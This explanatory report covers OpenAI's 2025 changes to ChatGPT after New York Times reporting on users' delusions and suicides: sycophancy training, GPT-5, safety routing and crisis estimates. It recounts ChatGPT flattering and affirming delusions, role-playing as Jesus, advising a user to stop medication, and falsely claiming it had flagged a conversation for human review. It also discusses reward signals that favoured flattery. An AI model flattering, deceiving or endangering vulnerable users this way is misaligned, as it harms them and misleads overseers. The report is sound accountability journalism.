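# OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT after Kashmir Hill's reporting

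## What Hill reported and how OpenAI responded

ChatGPT, the main product of the American AI company OpenAI, had about 700 million weekly users by August 2025. That spring and summer, newspapers began to report on users who had lost touch with reality or become suicidal during very long conversations with it. The coverage often refers to sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user even when this means saying something false or acting against the user's interest. It also refers to delusional spirals, which are long exchanges in which a chatbot keeps affirming a false belief and the belief grows stronger. Between August and October 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT, began sending some sensitive messages to a different model, added parental controls, estimated how many of its users show signs of crisis, and named a council of outside experts.

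Kashmir Hill, the technology journalist who reported several of the best-known cases, joined The New York Times in 2019, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Kashmir Hill*. She also wrote *Your Face Belongs to Us*, a book about a facial recognition start-up.

### The stories

Hill's first long account of the problem, *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling*, appeared in The New York Times on 13 June 2025. It focused on Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old Manhattan accountant with no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality. In May he asked ChatGPT about the theory that the world is a simulation. Over the next week, ChatGPT told him that he was a special soul planted in a false system, and advised him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medicine and to keep away from other people. He followed the advice and chatted for up to 16 hours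 a day. Hill also described Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old man diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, who fell in love with a character in his ChatGPT conversations and came to believe that OpenAI had killed her. Police shot and killed him during the crisis that followed.

The only measurement in the June story came from Vie McCoy of Morpheus Systems, an AI research firm, who gave 38 models prompts that suggested psychosis, such as a user's claim to be divine. GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, affirmed such claims 68 percent of the time. OpenAI did not give Hill an interview, but said in a statement that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might "reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior" and developing ways to measure the chatbot's emotional effects.

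On 8 August, Hill and her colleague Dylan Freedman reported the case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (Hill and Freedman, 2025) traced how a question about pi led to 300 hours of conversation over 21 days and convinced Brooks that he had found a formula capable of taking down the internet. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. He broke free of this belief by describing the work to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance of its being true close to zero.

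Brooks gave Hill and Freedman his whole chat history. To test how far the problem was specific to ChatGPT, the reporters gave parts of the conversation to Gemini and to Claude, the chatbot of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and both responded much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had earlier recognized the story as false because it received the whole story in a first message, with no prior conversation. The test was small, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time, but it is evidence against treating the failure as OpenAI's alone. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation, saw signs that Brooks had a manic episode with psychotic features, but his own therapist did not think he was psychotic.

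Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in California in April 2025. Hill's New York Times article *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025) described his months of conversation with ChatGPT. Its replies repeatedly urged him to call a helpline or tell someone how he felt, but at other times they gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from letting his family know. His mother, a social worker and therapist, was devastated that she had received no alert that he was in danger. On 26 August, the day the article was published, his parents filed the first known wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. Hill quoted the exchanges from their complaint because the family kept the full transcript private. OpenAI later argued in court that the quotations were selective and that ChatGPT had pointed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times (Tuquero,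 2025). Hill wrote that it was impossible to know with certainty whether the chatbot caused his death.

Hill's last big piece of the year, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), shifted focus from the users to the company. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and some anonymously. By then, the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. Reporters happened to find these cases, so they don't show how common such crises are, and the conversations did not necessarily cause them. OpenAI had no better count for the spring and early summer because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation,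 and did not yet search conversations for self-harm or distress.

| Date (2025) | Reporting and outside events | OpenAI's step |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June | Times story on Eugene Torres | Statement to the paper |
| 4 August | | Break reminders in long sessions |
| 7 August | | GPT-5 becomes the default model |
| 8 August | Times story on Allan Brooks | |
| 26 August | Times story on Adam Raine; his parents sue | Post on safeguards, failures and plans |
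| 2 September | | A 120-day plan |
| 11 September | Federal Trade Commission opens its chatbot inquiry | |
| 29 September | | Parental controls |
| 3 October | | Update to GPT-5 for users in distress |
| 14 October | | Expert Council on Well-Being and AI |
| 27 October | | Estimates of users showing signs of crisis |
| November | Times account of OpenAI's decisions | |

### The post of 26 August

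On the day of the Raine story, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), its fullest account that summer of what ChatGPT was supposed to do when a user was in danger. OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to respond with supportive language. Classifiers, automated systems that label messages, blocked replies that broke the rules, with stricter protection for minors and logged-out users. ChatGPT would refer users who expressed suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain, or an international directory elsewhere. It also suggested taking a break during very long sessions. OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

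OpenAI deliberately chose to have ChatGPT keep talking to suicidal users. A member of its safety team told The New York Times that an earlier version of the chatbot had offered a hotline and otherwise declined to engage. Experts advised that continued dialogue might give better support, and users found the cut-off jarring, so the company had the chatbot share crisis resources and continue the conversation. This approach depends heavily on how the model behaves late in long conversations.

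OpenAI conceded there that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones, so a model that had first recommended a hotline might eventually give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. Classifiers had also underrated the severity of some content and let it through. The early work had focused on acute self-harm and did not cover other kinds of crisis. OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might respond with curiosity and so strengthen the belief. Torres and Brooks had both gone through crises that the early work did not cover.

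The post made promises in four areas:

- For more kinds of crisis, an update to GPT-5 would bring the user back to reality. It would tell the sleepless driver that lack of sleep is dangerous and that he should rest first.
- Emergency services would be one click away and local helplines would cover more countries. OpenAI was also exploring a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute.
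- Trusted contacts might take the form of one-click messages or calls to friends and family, with suggested wording. OpenAI was considering an opt-in under which ChatGPT would itself reach out to a chosen person in severe cases.
- Teenagers would get stronger guardrails and, "soon", parental controls. They might also be able to name an emergency contact, with a parent's oversight.

Some of these commitments were much firmer than others. OpenAI was working on the GPT-5 update and parental controls were coming soon, but it was still exploring the ideas of a therapist network and trusted contacts and gave no date for either.

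OpenAI treated threats to others and self-harm differently when deciding whether to contact the police. If its systems detect a user planning to harm someone else, a small team of human reviewers reads the conversation. The team can ban the account, and OpenAI may go to the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", to respect the privacy of such conversations. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* illustrated the risk of not reporting with the case of a 29-year-old woman who had asked ChatGPT for help with her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her, but it also did not report the danger, which a human therapist would have had to do.

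### What "following" can mean

News outlets tended to describe these steps as following the stories. Madhyamam, an Indian news site, wrote that the break reminders followed reports that included the June investigation in the Times. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) said OpenAI had announced the controls "following a lawsuit". Both have the order of events right but offer no evidence of cause, and OpenAI's posts of 4 August, 26 August and 2 September don't name Hill or any of the people she wrote about. By contrast, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a July paper on sycophancy by four former federal technology officials, states that Hill's June article prompted it.

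OpenAI had begun some of the work before Hill's June story, so the story cannot have been what first alerted the company. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked deputies to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar". OpenAI hired a psychiatrist to work on model safety the same month. In late April it withdrew an update that flattered users excessively. In its post-mortem, which Georgetown Law quotes, the company acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

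Break reminders are the best-documented case of a measure that OpenAI revived in response to reports of harm. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Based on this, the safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the suggestion was set aside until months later, "after reports of how severe the effects were on some users". Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't specify whose reports these were. They may have included Hill's, but OpenAI was also hearing from users directly, and other news outlets were covering the story.

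OpenAI introduced the reminders with its post of 4 August, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), in which it admitted that GPT-4o had at times "[fallen] short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It also said that it was convening an advisory group and had worked with more than 90 physicians on ways to grade long conversations. For over a month before that, as Landymore complained in *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users*, the company had mostly sent news outlets the same statement whatever the case. The post appeared four days before the Brooks story and GPT-5 one day before it, so the story's publication caused neither. But OpenAI could have been responding to the reporting when it wrote the post, because reporters question a company before they print. Hill and Freedman had sent it parts of Brooks's transcript, and Brooks himself had complained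 to customer support, where an agent conceded "a critical failure in the safeguards". GPT-5 is less likely to have been a response, since a new default model takes far longer to build than a newspaper takes to check quotations.

On 26 August, OpenAI said that it had meant to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to speak sooner. It is less clear whether the cases also changed its plans. The Verge's *OpenAI will add parental controls for ChatGPT following teen's death* presented the detailed post as a response to the criticism that spread after OpenAI's brief statement of condolence. But the statement in the archived text of Hill's article already mentions emergency services, trusted contacts and teen protections, three of the four areas in the post. The article also reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had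 sent staff a Slack message pointing to a blog post. Unless the Times added those passages later in the day, OpenAI had most of its answer ready before the public reacted.

A week later, OpenAI set out its plans for the next 120 days in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) and insisted that the work was "already underway". It said it had begun convening the expert council and building features for families "earlier this year". The 4 August post supports the claim about the council, since it mentions the advisory group. It doesn't mention parental controls, and we have only OpenAI's word that work on them had started earlier. The 2 September post also included a plan, not mentioned in the August posts, to send conversations that show acute distress to a slower, more careful model. This could be a response to the Raine case, or simply a use for the automatic switching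 between models introduced with GPT-5.

Hill's reporting was one of several pressures on OpenAI. In early August, another newsroom published an analysis of public ChatGPT logs and found chatbots reinforcing delusions of religious awakening and scientific discovery, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The dangerous consequences of chatbot delusions*. In the last week of August, The Wall Street Journal reported that a man had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoia. The effect of the Raines' lawsuit is especially hard to separate from that of Hill's article, because the two appeared on the same day and drew on the same complaint. On 11 September, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to provide information about chatbots and children, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) reported.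 The order could not have prompted the parental controls, because OpenAI had already promised them within a month.

Better evidence would have to come from inside OpenAI. Product plans from early June and July would show whether the company had made anything a higher priority after the Torres story. A message in which a manager cites an article as the reason for funding a feature would be stronger still. Such records may come out in the lawsuits, which now include those by Brooks and six other plaintiffs that Hill (2025) noted on Bluesky in November. For now, the closest evidence is the Times' employee interviews. In reporting on them, Hill and Valentino-DeVries credit the MIT study, the April episode and users' troubling conversations, reported online and in emails, with making the company see the pattern, and do not claim that the Times' own reporting did so.

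The psychiatrist Allen Frances questioned OpenAI's motives in Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025), published on 26 August in response to the post of 4 August. He welcomed the promises but asked whether they were a public relations ploy or a legal manoeuvre. Citing the company's record, especially its change from a non-profit research laboratory into a business, he concluded that "widespread and dramatic media coverage" had shamed it into acting. He offered no inside evidence for this, and he credited the coverage as a whole. He was content for OpenAI to do the right thing for the wrong reasons, as long as it stayed scared.

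OpenAI says that safety and its commercial interests are aligned. In the 4 August post, it said that it did not aim to hold people's attention and judged ChatGPT by whether users did what they came to do, though it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Andrea Vallone, a safety research lead at the company, told Hill and Freedman that it was optimising for retention rather than engagement, meaning that it wanted people to come back regularly but not stay for hours. In October, however, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

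## Making the model less flattering and rerouting distressed users

### The April update

OpenAI finishes training its chat models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. Some signals reward accuracy or safety and others reward answers that users like, so the model's character depends on how they are weighted. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the update taught the model to give more answers of that kind. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI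 published the same week, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and tested the best few on a small share of users. Those users preferred a version staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, on 25 April. By Sunday, complaints had led the company to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

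Accounts of the internal warning differ. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI promised to add one, and to hold back future launches over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

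The rollback restored a version called GG, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date to 27 March. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Altman conceded publicly that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was among them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Torres and Brooks both had their crises in May, after the rollback, so withdrawing HH did not solve the problem.

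### Training GPT-5 against flattery

Changing a system prompt is quick but has a limited effect on how a model answers. With GPT-5, OpenAI went further and changed the training. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the model's safety tests, the company took conversations that resembled real ones and scored the model's answers for sycophancy. It then used the scores as a reward signal, so that the model earned less reward for flattering answers.

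OpenAI then tested the models offline on a fixed set of messages that might elicit flattery, with lower scores being better. GPT-4o scored 0.145. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, which is 64 percent lower, and its reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 0.040. In early live tests of the fast model, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

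These are large drops, and the live result is more persuasive because it comes from real conversations. It is less clear what they mean for someone like Brooks. In its account of the test, OpenAI did not explain what a score of 0.145 means or whether people or another model did the scoring. The live figures come from a random sample of answers, most of which presumably went to people with ordinary questions, so the average could fall by 70 percent while the rare, very long conversations that Hill reported changed much less. OpenAI treated emotional dependency and mental distress as separate problems that it was still researching and found hard to measure.

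OpenAI also trained the model on the same kind of score that it then reported. If the scoring caught open praise but missed a subtler habit, such as finding some merit in every theory a user proposes, training would remove the praise but leave the habit, and the score would still improve. If users' approval still counts elsewhere in the training, the process could even favour flattery that people enjoy and the scoring misses. Eight days before GPT-5 came out, Georgetown Law relayed a similar warning from AI experts that later models might flatter more skilfully than the April update, whose flattery had been obvious. The published scores could not show whether this happened to GPT-5. A better check would use graders whose judgments had played no part in the training.

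OpenAI has kept adjusting the tone since then. Its release notes describe GPT-5.2 Instant, a later fast model, as becoming "more conversational" in January 2026 and "more measured and grounded" in February. In March, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which encourage users to keep talking. HH had also encouraged this too much. The notes give no sycophancy scores for these versions, so they don't show whether sycophancy has fallen since August 2025.

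### Why long conversations are harder

A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. After several hundred messages that treat a theory as true, a sudden objection would break the pattern. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, said in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* that chatbots in long conversations can find it difficult to recognize that they have wandered into absurd territory and correct course. In *Nature Mental Health*, Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a person's own biases strengthen each other over extended use. Their simulations show that such a loop is possible, but not how often it happens.

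Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024 after nearly four years, analyzed one such conversation. Brooks gave him the full transcript of more than a million words, and Adler ran parts of it through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released in March 2025 for research on emotional well-being. Zeff (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90 percent affirmed his uniqueness.

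Adler argued that OpenAI could have caught this while it was happening. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the company had the classifiers but their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Zeff, however, wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI was running safety classifiers on conversations at the time. The percentages come from one man's chats, and it is hard to say how unusual they are without the same count for ordinary conversations. They also give only an overall level, so they can't show when during the three weeks the safeguards failed.

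At the end of the transcript, when Brooks realized that he had been misled, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had done so, and later that the case was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such function (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, 2025). Brooks then wrote to the company's support team about severe psychological harm, and one of the first replies explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

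Adler recommended better-staffed support teams, searches for at-risk users based on concepts instead of keywords, and nudges to start new chats more often. Brooks's escape supports the advice about new chats, since Gemini cast doubt on his discovery when given the story without the earlier conversation. But ChatGPT can still draw on stored details about a user in a new chat, and OpenAI acknowledged in its May post-mortem that this memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

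OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress. Later that month, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. That test concerned self-harm and suicide, whereas Brooks's problem was a false belief about mathematics.

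### Safety routing

OpenAI began testing a second remedy, safety routing, on the last weekend of September 2025. When an automated system detects a sensitive moment in a conversation, such as signs of acute distress, it sends the message to a different model, regardless of which model the user has chosen. OpenAI first used GPT-5's reasoning model for these messages. Routing applies message by message, so the user's chosen model can take over again once the subject changes. ChatGPT does not announce the switch, but it will name the active model if the user asks.

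OpenAI had two reasons to expect better answers from a reasoning model. The model spends longer on the context before it replies, and OpenAI trains it with deliberative alignment, which teaches it to reason about written safety rules before answering. OpenAI reported that in its tests, reasoning models followed those rules more consistently and were harder to talk out of them. That resistance matters when a user has been pushing in one direction for hours. Still, Microsoft's testers had found before the release that the reasoning model had room to improve at detecting and responding to some kinds of distress.

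GPT-4o users may have gotten most of the benefit just from leaving that model. On the sycophancy test, GPT-5's fast model scored close to the reasoning model and far better than GPT-4o.

On 3 October, less than a week after the testing began, OpenAI announced that sensitive messages from users of non-reasoning models would go to its fast model, by then called GPT-5 Instant, instead of a reasoning model. It had updated GPT-5 Instant to recognize distress more accurately, calm the conversation and point people to crisis services. According to OpenAI's release notes, the fast model now did "just as well" as the reasoning model on these questions, though the notes include no figures to support this. GPT-5 Instant also answers sooner, which can help a person in crisis, but a month earlier OpenAI had presented slower reasoning as the advantage of rerouting.

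Routing can help only if the system detects that something is wrong. OpenAI gave acute distress as its example, but a person in a delusional spiral may feel wonderful. Brooks believed for much of his three weeks that he was making a great discovery. Adler's classifiers instead checked for constant agreement from ChatGPT, which can be present even when the user seems happy.

*OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (Bellan, 2025) reported that some adults objected to the switching itself, accusing OpenAI of treating them like children and making a service they paid for worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teens* also reported complaints that the system was paternalistic and not transparent. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on X that the switch was temporary, that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, and that OpenAI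 wanted to learn from real use before a wider rollout.

Turley's reply addresses how long a switch lasts. It is a weaker answer on consent, because users could not decline the switch, and only a partial answer on transparency, because people have to suspect a switch before they think to ask. Telling someone that the system has judged them to be unwell could drive them away at a bad moment, which is a reason for discretion. But OpenAI could still have told users afterwards or shown the model's name beside each answer.

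### Outside tests of GPT-5

Two outside groups compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and both found GPT-5 safer. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested the two models with a team of Stanford psychiatrists. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved and had also read Brooks's transcript for the Times, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It also gave advice suited to specific conditions, such as depression or an eating disorder, where a weaker model might only recommend a crisis line. But it could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, responded that the company had made "meaningful improvements" to its safeguards in long conversations.

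The MIT lab that had studied ChatGPT users with OpenAI simulated mental health crises in conversations with chatbots. GPT-5 did significantly better than its predecessor but still faltered when the simulated user described feeling addicted to chatbots. This is awkward for OpenAI because the lab's earlier study had found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users.

The tests are valuable because OpenAI did not grade them and the psychiatrists were qualified to judge the advice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not specify whether the groups tested GPT-5 before or after the 3 October update, so the failings could belong to a version that OpenAI had already replaced. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test the chat interfaces people actually use. They usually connect through the API, the channel for software developers, where features such as routing may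 be missing. The paper's own audit used conversations of 20 turns, which is still very short compared with Brooks's 300 hours.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on 7 August. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. The company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had asked for more time to move work such as coming up with creative ideas to another model.

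OpenAI kept GPT-4o available until 13 February 2026, so paying users could keep talking to the model in Hill's stories for six months after GPT-5's release. GPT-5's training did not affect those conversations until the routing tests began in late September. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day. With about 800 million people using ChatGPT each week in late 2025, that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described another revolt, partly over the newer model's colder personality.

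OpenAI also tried to make the newer models more likeable. In April it had promised a choice of personalities, and by November users could pick settings such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". In mid-October, Altman announced that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and presented this as a reason to let ChatGPT act more like a friend again. A friendly chatbot isn't necessarily sycophantic, since it can still tell users they are wrong. But the August sycophancy scores predate these settings, so they can't show whether the friendly one agrees too readily.

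Turley declared his "Code Orange" in the same month, setting a target of 5 percent more daily users and blaming "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Daily return was one of the measures on which HH had beaten its rivals in April, so the people improving ChatGPT were again working towards a number that had once favoured the wrong model. This does not show that OpenAI weakened any safeguard to reach the target, and a company can raise daily use in harmless ways, such as making answers faster. OpenAI's protection against a repeat was its promise in May to block a launch over bad behaviour even when users liked the model.

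### A hard case: Michael Lines

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, attempted suicide on 28 March 2025 after weeks of religious conversation with ChatGPT. He survived and sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4o throughout. The complaint's claims are allegations, and Lines's lawyers chose the passages it quotes.

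Lines had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication. The complaint alleges that on 1 March he wrote that he believed he was the son of man, and then that he worried he was "just in a crazy delusion". ChatGPT suggested a divine calling and told him that doubt was part of the journey. By 21 March it was writing as Jesus. When Lines objected the next day that this was "GPT manipulation", it tried to convince him that it was real. On the day of the attempt, it allegedly told him that he had made his choice and that his absence would change little. He was talking to it again by 3 April, while still in hospital.

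The dates in this case fit poorly with OpenAI's account of what went wrong. GG came out one day before the attempt, and HH four weeks after it. The release notes list no other update to GPT-4o between 29 January and 27 March, so nearly all of these exchanges took place on a version older than both. If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT was reinforcing delusions before the two updates that Altman called too sycophantic, and reverting to the version before GG would not have been enough to stop it.

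The case shows what GPT-5 and safety routing would have to handle, though it is not evidence that they fail, because neither existed at the time. Lines often wrote of going "home" or "offline", which a system looking for acute distress might take for religious or technical talk. At other times he wrote plainly that he was suffering and needed help, and routing would have been more likely to work then. A less flattering model might also have engaged with his own doubts at the start of March. By the end of the month, the danger came from a role-play that had built up over many exchanges, and Vasan found that GPT-5 still missed such patterns.

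## The October 2025 figures and the expert council

The internet ethicist Irina Raicu recalled in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that Hill ended one of her June articles by asking how common it was for chatbot users to break with reality. OpenAI published an estimate on 27 October 2025, in a post that also reported how well its 3 October update was working.

### The weekly estimates

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users |
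|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI published only the percentages. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users that Altman had recently announced. The Australian Psychological Society did the same calculation for the first two rows. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The rows can't be added to get a total because some people showed more than one sign, so the number of different people could be anywhere from 1.2 million to almost 3 million a week.

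OpenAI called the conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare". Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, told reporters that 0.07 percent was "actually quite significant" at population scale, according to Arise News. Both descriptions are fair, because any given user is very unlikely to be in crisis this week, but 0.07 percent of weekly users is 560,000 people, as many as live in a large city.

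OpenAI's system looked for signs in what people typed, and no clinician examined those people, so the estimates are not diagnoses. They also can't show a trend, because OpenAI had published no earlier figure. They cover a single week, and the total for a year may not be much higher if the same people show signs week after week, but it could be many times higher if most recover and others take their place.

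The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. OpenAI pointed out that distress exists in every society and that any service with so many users will have some who are in distress. People may tell ChatGPT about a crisis it didn't cause. To find out whether ChatGPT played a part, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots. Emotional attachment is a partial exception, because nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it.

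Hospital records can supply some of the missing information, since they show when a patient fell ill. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) described a study of such cases at one large medical centre, where 61 percent involved people in a first episode of psychosis. Many of these people would not yet have had a diagnosis, so a safeguard that relied on users disclosing one would miss them. The study cannot be used to estimate how common such cases are among ChatGPT's users.

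### Why rare events are hard to count

OpenAI warned that when something is this uncommon, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. It compared the problem to screening for a rare disease. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is in crisis, and that a detector catches 99 percent of those users but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Out of 10 million users, the detector would flag 990 of the 1,000 in crisis and 9,999 who are not. Only about 9 percent of the 10,989 flagged users would be in crisis.

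Anyone who simply counted the flags would report that 0.11 percent of users were in crisis, eleven times the true share. If engineers halved the rate of false alarms, the reported figure would drop to 0.06 percent even though just as many users were in crisis.

Those numbers are hypothetical. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates or say whether it had corrected the estimates for false alarms, so the true shares could be well below the published ones. They could also be higher, because some people in crisis give few signs of it in writing. Someone like Brooks might not have counted toward the 0.07 percent, which refers to possible emergencies, because OpenAI treats an isolated delusion as a less severe signal.

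### What the October update improved

OpenAI had written detailed guides to good and bad answers in sensitive conversations, and outside experts had reviewed them. The company calls an answer that does not fully meet the guide an "undesired response". In one of its examples of a good answer, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The answer is that no aircraft or outside force can do that. It also includes some ways to calm down and a question about whether the user could talk to a professional, a friend or a relative.

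The company evaluated the update by analyzing real conversations between users and ChatGPT, having clinicians grade answers, and running automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Emotional reliance here means attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

| Kind of conversation | Fall in undesired responses in production traffic, compared with the GPT-5 of 15 August | Fall in undesired responses as graded by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Answers meeting OpenAI's standard on the hard test, August and October GPT-5 |
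|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% (677 answers) | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 answers) | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 answers) | 50% and 97% |

The production figures come closest to what users experienced, but OpenAI reported how much the rate of bad answers fell without giving the starting rate. A 65 percent reduction could be a drop from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent, which would leave very different numbers of people with bad answers. For conversations about suicide, OpenAI credited the fall to additional safeguards as well as the new model, so the update alone may have achieved less.

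The clinicians' grades matter most for the cases Hill reported because they compare the new model with GPT-4o. They are also the least favorable results. In hard conversations about psychosis and mania, the new model gave 39 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, which is still about three for every five.

Clinicians reached the same verdict on 71 to 77 percent of answers, which OpenAI called fair reliability. If good and bad answers were equally common, random verdicts would agree half the time, which would put the clinicians about midway between chance and full agreement. Their disagreement doesn't cancel out an average difference over hundreds of answers, but it does mean that a score of 92 percent measures how well the model follows OpenAI's guide, and that a sizeable minority of competent clinicians might mark some of the same answers differently.

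The jump from 27 to 92 percent is the most striking result and the easiest to misread. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that another AI model did the grading and that OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models had handled badly. Choosing cases this way can exaggerate the difference between models. If two models each fail in 1 percent of conversations, but in different ones, and both are tested on 1,000 of the first model's failures, the first will score zero and the second close to 100 percent, although they are equally good.

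Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect on OpenAI's test was surely smaller than that. Still, there is a hint of it in the addendum. The mental health and emotional reliance tests were new, and OpenAI ran them on the August model only in retrospect. On two self-harm tests that already existed when that model came out, the gains were modest, from 87.4 to 93.3 percent and from 80.5 to 89.0 percent. But those gains may have been modest because OpenAI had worked on self-harm for years and had more left to fix elsewhere. Either way, the August model's 27 percent does not mean that it failed nearly three out of four people with delusions. OpenAI itself wrote that error rates on these tests did not represent ordinary use.

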